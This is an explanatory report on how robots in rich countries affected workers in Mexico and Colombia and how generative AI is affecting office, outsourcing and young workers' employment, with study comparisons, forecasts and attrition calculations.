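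Suppose the labour to assemble a television costs $24 in Ohio and $5 in Mexico, and shipping the parts and the finished set costs $3. The company saves $16 a set by using Mexican workers. If robots can do the job in Ohio for $7, it saves another dollar by moving the work back. It could also put the robots in Mexico, but it would still pay for shipping. Faber adds that installing a robot costs another 40 to 150 percent of its purchase price, and that the specialists who do it are easier to find in the United States.

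Bringing work home like this is called reshoring, but Mexican workers can lose out even if no factory moves. A company may decide not to open its next plant in Mexico, or an American firm with robots may win orders from a Mexican supplier. *The Political Economy of Automation and Fragmented Production* (Boix, González-Rostani and Owen, 2026) describes how the air-conditioner maker Carrier received subsidies to keep production in the United States and spent them on automation, which reduced the need for production workers on both sides of the border.

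Robots can also create work abroad. An American factory that grows because of its robots may order more of the parts that people still make by hand, and Mexican firms can buy cheaper American materials. Faber cites research finding that robots in rich countries generally increased imports from developing countries, but that robots in the United States did not.

### Which Mexican areas were exposed

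Faber divided Mexico into 1,805 commuting zones, which are groups of municipalities that many people travel between for work. The method resembles the one Giuntella and colleagues later used for Chinese cities, but Faber counted only workers in export factories and only the American robots that plausibly compete with them.

Suppose American electronics firms add 40,000 robots and imports from Mexico equal 2 percent of the industry's output. The method treats 2 percent of the robots, or 800, as competing with Mexican workers. If Mexico's electronics maquiladoras employ 160,000 people, that is five robots per thousand workers. A border city where those factories employ 30 percent of all workers scores 1.5, and an inland town where they employ 1 percent scores 0.05.

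Faber counted factory jobs as of 1990, before robots were common. Only 251 of the 1,805 zones had any maquiladora workers that year, so the rest score zero. Faber used robot numbers in Europe to predict those in the United States, for the same reason that Giuntella and colleagues used them to predict numbers in China. Robot figures by industry for the United States begin in 2004, so Faber assumed that earlier robots were divided among industries in the same way as later ones.

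### How many jobs Mexico missed

One more competing robot per thousand workers reduced the growth of the employment rate by 0.58 percentage points a decade. The employment rate here is the share of working-age people who work for a private employer. The national estimate follows in three steps:

- The average zone gained 0.30 competing robots per thousand workers a decade, so its employment rate grew by 0.30 × 0.58, or 0.17 points, less than it would have without them.
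- Over the 25 years from 1990 to 2015, that adds up to about 0.43 points.
- With an average of 62 million people of working age, 0.43 percent is about 270,000 jobs.

American industry installed about 234,000 robots between 1993 and 2015, so each one reduced employment in Mexico by slightly more than one job. Mexico's employment rate rose by 6.5 points over the same period, so these are mostly jobs that it did not gain. The total leaves out any jobs that robots created across the whole country, for example by making goods cheaper.

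American robots had no measurable effect in the 1990s and a clear one between 2000 and 2015. The timing fits the growth of robot use, but American imports from China also surged after 2000. Controlling for Chinese competition, tariff changes and the spread of computers reduced Faber's estimate from 0.75 points to 0.58.

Faber also checked the estimate against exports. In a zone with average exposure, American robots reduced the growth in exports per worker by about $1,600 between 2004 and 2014. Exports per worker still grew by about $8,200, so Faber put the loss at roughly 20 percent and applied that share to the 2 million people in export factories, which gives 400,000 jobs. That figure is too high, because $1,600 is a fifth of the growth in exports, not a fifth of all exports. If exports doubled over the decade, to about $16,400 per worker, the loss was just under 10 percent of their final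 level, or about 195,000 jobs.

### How much depends on electronics

Electronics and vehicles were Mexico's two largest export industries and the two with the most robots in the United States. Faber removed each of 19 industries in turn, and the estimate changed most without electronics or vehicles. It remained statistically significant each time, so neither industry alone explains the result. Exports fell in both, and most of the lost manufacturing jobs were in these two industries and a residual group of other manufacturers.

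When Faber left out the three most exposed zones, the border cities of Ciudad Acuña, Matamoros and Ciudad Juárez, the basic estimate of the effect fell by more than two-fifths and was statistically significant only at the loosest conventional level. American robots probably reduced employment elsewhere too, but the figure of 270,000 depends heavily on these three cities, as much as on any industry.

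No comparable study exists for Chinese electronics workers. Giuntella and colleagues based their estimates on robots in Chinese factories, so their estimates would not include an assembler in Dongguan who lost work to a robot in Texas.

### Why another study found no overall job loss

*Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler, 2019) also found that American robots hurt Mexican exports. One more robot per thousand American workers reduced the growth of exports per worker by about 6.7 percent. The average area's exposure rose by half a robot per thousand workers, so its loss was about 3.3 percent. Exports per worker in the average area roughly doubled over the same period.

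But they found no effect on the share of people in wage jobs. Manufacturing employment fell only where robots could do much of the existing work. In an area where 82 percent of jobs were replaceable, twice the average, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in manufacturing by 0.31 percentage points. Where few jobs were replaceable, manufacturing employment rose.

| | Faber | Artuc and colleagues |
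|---|---|---|
| Areas | 1,805 | 1,534 |
| What an area's score measures | Export-factory jobs as a share of all jobs, 1990 | Which industries its exports came from, 2004 |
| Effect of US robots on exports | Fell relative to other areas | Fell relative to other areas |
| Effect of US robots on total employment | Fell relative to other areas | None detected |
| Effect of robots inside Mexico | Unclear | Fewer wage jobs, more informal work |

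The two studies probably disagree largely because they score areas differently. Suppose a farming town and a border city each have 10,000 workers. In the town, 50 of them make car parts for export, and in the city 3,000 do. Neither place exports anything else. Artuc and colleagues' formula gives both places the same score, because car parts make up all of their exports. Faber's formula gives the city 60 times the town's score.

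If American robots eliminate a tenth of the export jobs in both the town and the city, exports fall by a similar percentage in each, and researchers can detect that with either formula. But the town loses 5 jobs, or 0.05 percent of its workforce, while the city loses 300, or 3 percent. Researchers using a formula that treats the two places as equally exposed will struggle to find an effect on total employment.

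The starting year, 2004, may also matter, because the number of export factories per person had already been falling for several years. If robots had already caused an area's most vulnerable factories to close, its 2004 exports would make it look less exposed than it had been.

Artuc and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that the fall in exports was too small to affect employment much. They also acknowledge that their data could easily have missed an effect. They would have needed about 1,000 more areas to detect an effect as large as the one they found for robots inside Mexico.

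They criticised a 2018 version of Faber's paper for treating each municipality as a separate labour market, estimating local exports from national totals and relying on census samples. The 2020 version groups municipalities into commuting zones and adds local export records, but still uses census samples. Faber's estimate is the better guide to total employment because its scores reflect how many people in an area depended on export factories.

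### What happened to the workers

Nobody has followed individual Mexican workers who lost jobs in this way, so the nearest evidence is the change in the number of people in each kind of work. Faber's estimates imply about 470,000 fewer machine operators, but only 330,000 fewer manufacturing jobs and 270,000 fewer jobs overall. Other manufacturing work, mainly manual crafts, made up for about 140,000 of the lost operator jobs, and work outside manufacturing, such as shop jobs and other services, made up for about 60,000. Some former operators probably took these jobs, but the data don't show whether they did or how much they earned.

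Faber estimated that men lost more jobs than women, and that people who had only finished primary school lost the most. Diaz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Automation, Economic Shocks, and Infant Mortality*, found large losses among low-skilled women of childbearing age and no significant effect on men. The second result is plausible because women did more than half of maquiladora work in 1990, but only 19 percent of all manufacturing work. The two studies differ even though both used commuting zones and 1990 maquiladora jobs, so results for particular groups seem to depend heavily on the details of the calculation.

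Some people also moved away or did not move in. For each additional competing robot per thousand workers, employment grew about 4.6 percent less over a decade and the working-age population about 3.4 percent less. If people leave along with the jobs, the employment rate understates the loss. This result weakened when Faber allowed for a separate long-term trend in each zone, and Artuc and colleagues found no effect on migration.

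Many other people probably turned to informal work, such as self-employment, day labour or unpaid work in a family business. Faber's employment rate leaves out the self-employed, so a machine operator who starts a food stall counts as a lost job, just like one who finds no other work. Diaz-Gutierrez found that women in exposed areas moved into self-employment and that household earnings fell.

Artuc and colleagues measured informal work directly, but the increase they found came from robots in Mexican factories, not American ones. One more robot per thousand Mexican workers raised the informal share of employment by about 0.16 points. It also reduced wage employment without measurably changing total employment, which suggests that people replaced lost wage jobs with informal work. Workers aged 15 to 24 lost the most wage jobs.

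Brookings' *Are robots in Michigan destroying jobs in Chihuahua?* argues that Mexico may suffer more from failing to adopt new technology than from robots abroad. Using robots in Mexico could make its exporters more competitive, but that would not necessarily help workers who ended up in informal jobs.

Formal jobs in Mexico also bring health insurance. Diaz-Gutierrez found that women in exposed areas became less likely to have insurance through an employer, and that infant mortality rose by 0.17 to 0.19 deaths per thousand births, or slightly more than 1 percent. The increase was among babies whose mothers had no insurance, and the availability of hospital beds and pediatricians did not explain it.

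Boix and colleagues studied wages, crime and voting between 1999 and 2024. They found that manufacturing wages grew more slowly in exposed areas, though this estimate is significant only at the loosest conventional level. Their employment figures come from Faber's data, so they do not independently confirm the job losses.

They also found more organised crime in exposed areas, using an index based on news reports, but no effect on property crime. They argue that people with fewer legal jobs were easier for gangs to recruit. The data cover places rather than people, so they do not show whether former factory workers joined gangs, though the explanation may be right. The results for homicide are weaker, and the paper gives an impossibly high average rate for 2018 of 608 per 10,000 people. Support also grew in these areas for the left-wing party Morena, which promised higher minimum wages and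 more state support for industry.

### Colombian workers followed one by one

Unlike Mexico, Colombia has data that track the same people over several years. It also has very few robots of its own, which makes the effect of American robots easier to separate. Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo (2025), in *US Robots and their Impacts in Developing Countries*, used social security data to follow 2.9 million formal workers from 2009 to 2016. They compared workers in industries that had gained many robots in the United States with workers in industries that had gained few.

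Workers in highly exposed industries earned less in total than workers in less exposed ones, and the researchers put the loss at 1.4 percent. This is probably 1.4 percent of one year's pay, or about five days' earnings, rather than 1.4 percent of everything the workers earned over the period. The larger loss would require the two groups to differ by about seven robots per thousand workers, but average exposure was below one.

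Most exposed workers did not lose their jobs. They worked for about as many years as other people and changed employers less often, but earned less per year. An earlier version of the research, *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics*, used data that began in 2011 and found lower employment as well as lower earnings.

What people did next made a difference:

- Those who moved to another company in the same industry had no measurable loss.
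- Those who moved to a different industry within the same broad sector lost more than the average exposed worker.
- Those who moved to another area also lost more than those who stayed.

This pattern suggests that experience in an industry is valuable and that workers lose some of that value when they leave. But workers choose whether to move, and those in the most trouble may be the ones who have to change industry or leave home.

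The loss was larger for older workers, higher earners and people at large companies. Exports to the United States fell mainly in the primary sector, which includes farming and mining, so the study is much weaker evidence about electronics assembly than the Mexican research.

The records cover only formal work. If a Colombian worker lost a factory job and began selling goods in the street, the data would show a year with no earnings, as if the person had stopped working.

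## What AI has done to office jobs so far, and what is forecast

Generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, reached most offices after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By late 2026, economists had found no broad loss of office jobs in the United States or Denmark. They did find that employment of people in their early twenties had declined in the American occupations where AI can do the most, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. They disagree about how much of that decline AI caused.

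Most of this research relies on AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that current AI systems could do or speed up. Like robot exposure, it measures potential use, not actual use.

### Young workers on American payrolls

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed a fixed set of firms, together employing 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, through June 2026 and divided occupations into fifths by AI exposure.

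Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a 15 percent shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

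Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth. Employment could grow despite the shortfall among 22- to 25-year-olds because they make up less than a tenth of the sample, and their shortfall equals about 1 percent of all the jobs in it.

The gap arose because employers hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Those already employed did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. Base pay changed little, though the data leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in the highly paid occupations that AI affects.

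The strongest sign that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes data on whether users hand tasks over to the model or work through them with it. Employment of young workers fell by 8 to 10 percent for each standard deviation increase in how much users handed over, and the effect shrank steadily with age. Where people mostly worked with the model, young workers' employment did not clearly fall, and employment of those over 40 rose slightly. A general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce this pattern.

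### Interest rates, degrees and earlier recessions

American interest rates began rising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing makes firms hire less. Remote work may have made employers reluctant to train beginners, and the pandemic disrupted the education of recent graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked each of these by comparing occupations that were similar in that respect. The table shows how much worse employment of 22- to 25-year-olds did in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed:

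| Held constant | Gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points (borderline) |
| All three | −8.0 points (indistinguishable from zero) |

Interest rates seem to make no difference, but the test is weak. The researchers measured sensitivity to interest rates using changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that make goods. This measure may not capture how the 2022 increases affected software companies or banks.

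Holding degrees constant matters much more, and the result is hard to interpret. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has more than 35 percent graduates, so exposure and education are difficult to separate. Holding degrees constant hides part of AI's effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university, but it removes a distortion if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates, 9 and 18 points, as the ends of a range.

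The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. By mid-2020, employment of young workers in them had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations, and it has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic gain, which had disappeared by late 2022. The other 17 came after that, and the gap was still widening in 2026.

ADP's clients may not be typical either, since the sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The same gap between 2022 and 2024 was 13.2 points at the ADP firms but 2.2 points in a large government survey, where the true figure could have been zero.

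In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) tested the pattern on public data. In official employer records through the end of 2025, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries fell about 16 percent relative to other industries and to workers aged 35 to 44. They made the same calculation for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, before ChatGPT existed, and found relative falls of 15 to 18 percent.

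An ordinary downturn can therefore produce a similar gap. In the earlier episodes, exposed industries cut older workers too, whereas this time older workers' employment held steady or rose slightly. Meng and Chen also could not rule out interest rates as a cause. Their estimate from a national household survey was about 12 percent, but it fell to 2 percent when they gave small groups of workers the same weight as large ones.

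### Danish firms that adopted AI and firms that did not

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked people whether they used AI instead of relying on exposure. Late in 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and customer support staff. They linked the answers to official records of each person's pay and hours through December 2024, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared.

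Pay and hours did not change. The estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent in either direction, even among people who used chatbots every day.

The work itself did change. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff, 93 percent of workers had used one at work and 19 percent said it saved them more than an hour a day. Most users spent the saved time on other tasks. About 17 percent of users at workplaces with some AI initiative had taken on new tasks, such as checking the chatbot's output, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who changed grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's, but there were too few of them to raise the average.

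Employment fell among young Danes in occupations exposed to AI, as it did in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire fewer young people than other workplaces, so adopting AI does not seem to have caused the decline.

The study's data stop in December 2024, when AI mainly meant chatbots and companies did not yet widely use agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. About 40 percent of workers whose employers did nothing to support chatbots had used one anyway, so the comparison group included AI users. The method would also miss any effect shared by workplaces with and without employer support, for instance if employers everywhere put off hiring because they expected AI to improve.

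### Why the results disagree

Workers' ages explain part of the disagreement. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes that Chandar, who also worked on the ADP study, found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in a national survey of workers. That result covers workers of all ages, which makes a fall confined to the youngest hard to see.

Pay and hiring also adjust at different speeds. Employers rarely cut the wages of existing staff, but they can easily leave a vacancy unfilled. A study of hiring can therefore find a large effect where a study of pay finds none. This cannot fully explain the different findings, because Humlum and Vestergaard looked at hiring too.

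Studies still disagree about whether firms that adopt AI slow their hiring of juniors. According to Meng and Chen, an American study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that they did, while the Danish study found that they did not. The two studies identified adopters differently. The American study used AI skills in job advertisements, which would pick out firms building AI into their business. The Danish study used workers' reports of whether their employer encouraged chatbots, which would include a law firm that had bought a few subscriptions.

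AI has probably contributed to the shortfall among young Americans, because it kept growing after the pandemic boom had unwound and is largest where people hand tasks over to AI. The evidence is consistent with AI causing anything from a small part of the 19 percent to most of it.

### Call centres and outsourcing in the Philippines and India

Outsourced office work is a good test because AI can already do much of it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (2025) ranked outsourcing as the Philippine industry with the highest share of jobs at risk of displacement. AI also helps these workers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents at one company, where an AI assistant helped agents solve 15 percent more problems per hour. Less experienced agents gained the most, and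 fewer agents quit.

A company whose staff solve 15 percent more problems needs about 13 percent fewer people for the same number of calls, so it would have to get 15 percent more calls to keep everyone employed.

So far the Philippine outsourcing industry has grown. It employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, and its call-centre and back-office segment added roughly 60,000 jobs that year, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI has made each call cheaper and that companies have therefore bought more of them. He also pointed to falling unemployment in the Philippines and India, according to Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (2026). The unemployment figures are weak support for his argument, because the Philippines has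 around 50 million workers, so if outsourcing companies cut 100,000 jobs, the unemployment rate there would rise by at most about 0.2 points.

The growth is slowing. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the industry's trade association cut its forecast for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The bottom of that range is below the 2025 level. The Straits Times notes that the old target would have required growth of 9.6 percent a year, so the cut partly corrects an unrealistic plan. American proposals to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad could also be holding back growth.

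Headcounts may also understate losses. Philippine employers can put workers on "floating status" for up to six months, which suspends their work without ending their employment. Ammachchi reports allegations that one American company, TTEC, did this to at least 1,500 call-centre workers. Former employees said the cause was the loss of a contract with the telecoms company Verizon. They did not blame AI, but call-centre workers have no way of knowing why a client cancelled.

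In India, hiring has slowed while sales have grown. Its five largest IT companies added 16,055 employees in the six months to September 2026, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). But CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs* (2026) reports that the biggest firms are hiring far fewer new graduates. The World Bank (2025) found that South Asian job listings in the occupations AI could most easily replace had fallen by about 20 percent relative to others since ChatGPT's release. *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2026), a set of slides by the bank's regional chief economist, Ohnsorge, shows that advertisements for outsourcing jobs fell while exports surged. Listings are only a rough guide to hiring, since companies sometimes advertise posts they don't intend to fill.

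Mishra, Kedia and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Jobs*, surveyed 651 people at Indian IT firms and found that entry-level hiring had slowed but total employment was still growing. Demand rose most for software developers and other technical occupations exposed to AI, the opposite of what we would expect if AI were simply replacing workers. OpenAI supported the research, and respondents mostly reported whether numbers had gone up or down, not by how much. About 44 percent expected AI to bring no major change in employment, 28 percent expected growth and 27 percent cuts.

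Contracts may change this. Reuters' *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026) reports that clients want steep price cuts and increasingly pay for results instead of hours. A supplier paid by the hour earns less when AI finishes a job faster, but one paid by result keeps the savings, so it has a much stronger reason to use fewer people.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimates that data-centre construction employs 319,000 more people than its earlier trend implied, but few laid-off marketing staff are likely to become electricians.

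Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. Investors would rather hear about new technology than about weak sales or too much hiring in 2021. In September 2025 Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, said the company had cut 4,000 customer-service roles because "I need less heads". Salesforce sells AI agents for customer service, so the statement also advertised its product. The claim that robots replaced 60,000 people at Foxconn's Kunshan site had a similar weakness, because the official who made it was promoting the city.

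The count covers only dismissals, so it also misses the people companies never hired, who account for the shortfall in the ADP data. It leaves out firms that keep quiet for fear of bad publicity, and it would miss foreign suppliers that lose a contract when an American client starts using AI. The 208,000 figure therefore reflects company statements, and it could overstate the layoffs AI caused while greatly understating the jobs AI removed.

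### Chinese rulings on dismissals because of AI

In China, an employer that blames AI for a dismissal can lose in court. The Labour Contract Law lets a company end a contract with ordinary severance if a "major change in objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. The dispute is over whether adopting AI counts as such a change.

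In December 2025 Beijing's human resources and social security bureau published an arbitration case about a worker who had collected map data by hand. The company switched to AI, closed the department and dismissed the worker. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own business decision, not an unavoidable outside event.

A court in Hangzhou reached a similar result in a case it publicised in spring 2026. After AI took over a quality-assurance supervisor's work, his company offered him a transfer with a 40 percent pay cut and dismissed him when he refused. The court held that AI did not make the contract impossible to perform and that the new post was not a reasonable offer.

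Under these rulings, dismissing a worker because of AI costs twice the ordinary severance, but companies can still shrink through attrition, as many Chinese factories have. The law doesn't help graduates who never get an interview. The rulings also give Chinese employers a reason not to mention AI when they cut staff, so a count like Goldman's would be even less reliable in China.

### AI's abilities are growing much faster than its effect on jobs

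METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes successfully half the time. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, so the longest time horizon could be nearly seven working weeks by late 2027.

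At this rate, time horizons would have grown about eightfold between July 2025 and June 2026, while the shortfall among young Americans in exposed occupations grew from 15 to 19 percent. The difference probably has several causes. METR's tasks are mostly in software and have answers that can be checked. A lawyer who receives a 40-page memo with an even chance of being right must still read all of it. Most jobs also include work that is hard to hand over, such as calming an angry customer or persuading a colleague.

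Companies also take time to reorganise. In the Indian survey, only 4 percent of IT firms had trained more than half of their staff in AI skills. Even at the Danish workplaces that did most to promote chatbots, only 28 percent of workers used one every day. The Danish data predate the one-hour time horizon of March 2025, so those workers were using much weaker systems than companies can buy now. The small effects measured so far are therefore poor evidence that the effects will stay small.

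### Three forecasts and how to check them

| Forecast | Made in | Main assumption | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic: AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years | 2025 | Companies use AI mainly to replace people, and do so quickly | Unemployment still well below 10 percent in 2030 |
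| Daron Acemoglu, economist: AI adds less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years | 2024, published 2025 | Companies find it worthwhile to automate only about 5 percent of tasks | A large, lasting rise in productivity growth |
| Philippine outsourcing association: 1.85 to 2.14 million workers in 2028 | 2026 | Revenue keeps growing faster than staff | A workforce outside that range |

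Humlum and Vestergaard cite Amodei and Acemoglu as the two ends of the debate. Amodei's forecast runs to 2030 and has not come true so far. American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America. In the ADP data, the young workers' shortfall grew by about four points in a year. As a rough projection, it would not reach 50 percent at that pace until about 2033, so the entry-level part of the forecast will come true on time only if the decline speeds up. That is possible given how fast AI is improving. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI, so his warning about AI's power is also advertising for it.

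In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about a fifth of American work tasks, and that companies would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks, within ten years. He estimated that cost savings of about 14 percent on these tasks would raise total productivity by about 0.7 percent over the decade (0.046 × 0.144).

The 23 percent figure is the weakest part of the forecast, because AI has become much cheaper and more capable since it was estimated. If companies automated all the exposed tasks and saved twice as much on each, the gain would be nearly nine times larger, though still under 6 percent over a decade. The forecast is also for output, not jobs. A company that replaces a call-centre agent with slightly cheaper software removes the job but adds almost nothing to productivity.

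In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that some kinds of work, especially customer support, would be "totally, totally gone". By May 2026 he was "delighted to be wrong" about how quickly AI would displace jobs, according to HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. His 2025 forecast gave no date, so it is hard to say what evidence would have proved it wrong.

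The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2 percent in rich ones, according to Business Today (2026). These figures describe potential and are not forecasts. Poorer countries have a lower figure because fewer of their people work in offices, not because their office workers are safer. The Philippine forecast is narrower in scope than any of these but will be the easiest to check, because the association publishes a headcount every year. Its range includes both a small decline and growth of about 4 percent a year.

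## Which factory findings carry over to AI and which do not

A finding about robots in factories should hold for AI in offices only if its cause exists there too. Factories could shrink without layoffs because many workers quit anyway. Office workers also quit, though less often. Factory work became safer because robots took over dangerous tasks, but few offices have such tasks.

| Factory finding | Likely cause | Does it hold for AI in offices? | Confidence |
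|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs disappear because firms stop hiring | People quit anyway, and dismissals are costly | Yes, mainly at the expense of the young | High |
| Firms that automate grow while others lose | Lower costs win customers | Yes, though adopters also hire fewer beginners | Moderate |
| Training goes to people with skills | Courses build on earlier knowledge, and firms train staff they expect to keep | Yes, when employers provide it | Moderate |
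| Headcount claims mislead | Big numbers bring publicity, and nobody audits them | Yes | Very high |
| Staff surveys miss the people who lost most | Those people have left | Yes | Very high |
| The least educated lose most | Robots do manual work | Probably not | Moderate |
| Injuries fall | Robots do dangerous work | No | High |
| Labour shortages protect workers | Few young people want factory jobs | Mostly not | Moderate |
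| Growing demand protects workers | Customers buy more | Unclear | Low |
| Workers fall back on land or service jobs | Migrants have farmland, and robots don't do service work | Land no, service jobs partly | Moderate |
| Hours rise and hourly pay falls | Workers make up for lower pay, or employers demand more | No sign of it among salaried staff | Low |
| Adoption is slow | Machines are expensive, break down and need reprogramming | Not for these reasons | High |

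### Vacancies that nobody fills

Factory managers in Guangdong avoided layoffs because dismissing people risked a dispute. Office employers have similar reasons to wait for people to leave, and studies from several countries suggest they are doing so.

In Sweden, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues used monthly tax records that list everyone on each employer's payroll. By the first half of 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 5.5 percent relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. Workers aged 31 to 49 were essentially unaffected. The fall came mainly from reduced hiring, as the change in departures was about a quarter as large. Swedish law encourages employers to adjust this way because it generally protects longer-serving staff from dismissal.

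Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found a similar pattern in the résumés of 65 million American workers. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Relative to other firms, junior employment at adopters began to fall in early 2023 and was about 9 percent lower after six quarters, while senior employment kept to its earlier trend. The decline came mainly from weaker hiring. Juniors became less likely to leave adopting firms, relative to those at other firms, and promotion rates rose slightly.

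Other evidence conflicts with this. Lodefalk and colleagues note that a study with a similar design found no comparable effect in Finland, and Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut their hiring of young people. Meng and Chen cite research that links the coding assistant Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. So there is strong evidence that employers who need fewer office workers cut hiring first, but weaker evidence on how many jobs AI has removed.

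Missing out on an office job can also do more lasting damage than missing out on a factory job. Phone assemblers can learn a station quickly and don't need experience to qualify for their next job. Office workers pick up much of their skill in their first few years, and Lodefalk and colleagues warn that firms that stop hiring beginners will later run short of experienced staff.

### How long a firm can rely on attrition

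If a share q of staff leaves each year and the employer replaces nobody, the share remaining after t years is (1 − q)^t. A 40 percent cut is complete when (1 − q)^t = 0.6, which takes t = ln 0.6 ÷ ln(1 − q) years.

The car-electronics company in Wu and Sun's study lost 50 to 60 percent of its production workers a year. At 55 percent, the company could cut its production workforce by 40 percent in about 0.6 years (0.511 ÷ 0.799) by not replacing workers who left. In an office where 15 percent leave each year, the same cut would take about 3.1 years (0.511 ÷ 0.163).

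| Staff who leave each year | Time to cut 10% | Time to cut 40% | Dismissals needed to cut 40 of 100 staff in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7 weeks | 8 months | None |
| 15% | 8 months | 3.1 years | 25 |
| 8% | 15 months | 6.1 years | 32 |

An office with 15 percent turnover can make a 10 percent cut through normal departures about as easily as the car-electronics company can make a 40 percent cut. But if the office has to shrink by 40 percent within a year, 15 of every 100 workers will leave on their own and it must dismiss another 25. It would probably dismiss more, because some of the 15 will have done work that AI cannot do, and the office will have to replace them.

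The last row matters because turnover is not fixed. People usually quit when they have another job, so if many offices stop hiring at the same time, fewer people will leave any of them. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a relative fall in departures among juniors at adopting firms, which may be an early sign of this. If turnover dropped from 15 to 8 percent, cutting staff by 40 percent through a hiring freeze would take about twice as long. As a freeze spreads across an industry, it reduces staff more slowly, and employers who want deep cuts will have to dismiss people.

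A low layoff rate is therefore almost no guide to how many jobs have gone in a phone factory, but in an office it is decent evidence that there has been no large, fast cut. It cannot rule out a small or slow one.

### Winners, losers and training

Firms that bought robots usually grew, partly by taking customers from firms that had not. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, American firms that invested more in earlier kinds of AI also grew faster in sales and employment, but the gains went mainly to larger firms and industries became more concentrated.

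The same article also cites evidence that after ChatGPT and the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared, freelancers in exposed occupations got less work and earned less, even those with strong records. Many of them lost work because their clients could now do it themselves, so a study of the clients' own staff would have missed the loss.

The pattern may be weaker for AI because a chatbot subscription costs far less than a robot. Humlum and Vestergaard found that most Danish employers in exposed occupations had taken some initiative on chatbots by late 2024, so early adopters may not keep their lead. But building AI into a company's work takes more money and staff than subscribing to a chatbot. The adopters that Hosseini and Lichtinger identified were larger than average, making up 3.7 percent of firms but about 16 percent of jobs.

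Companies that adopted robots in France and China tended to add workers overall. Companies that adopt AI can grow too, but the American ones cut back on beginners as they grew. A company can therefore report a growing workforce even as it offers fewer first jobs.

Training is also likely to favour people who already have an advantage. In Dongguan, electricians filled the robotics courses because they already understood some of the material, and few employers trained assemblers, who would soon quit. Offices have lower turnover and AI tools require less technical background, so more people may get some training. But employers will still train the people they plan to keep, and people they never hired won't get that training.

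In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues examined 1.9 million training courses that an American federal programme paid for between 2012 and 2024. They compared the trainees with similar people who had only received help looking for work. For trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI, the gain in earnings relative to that group rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Many of these trainees had been customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025).

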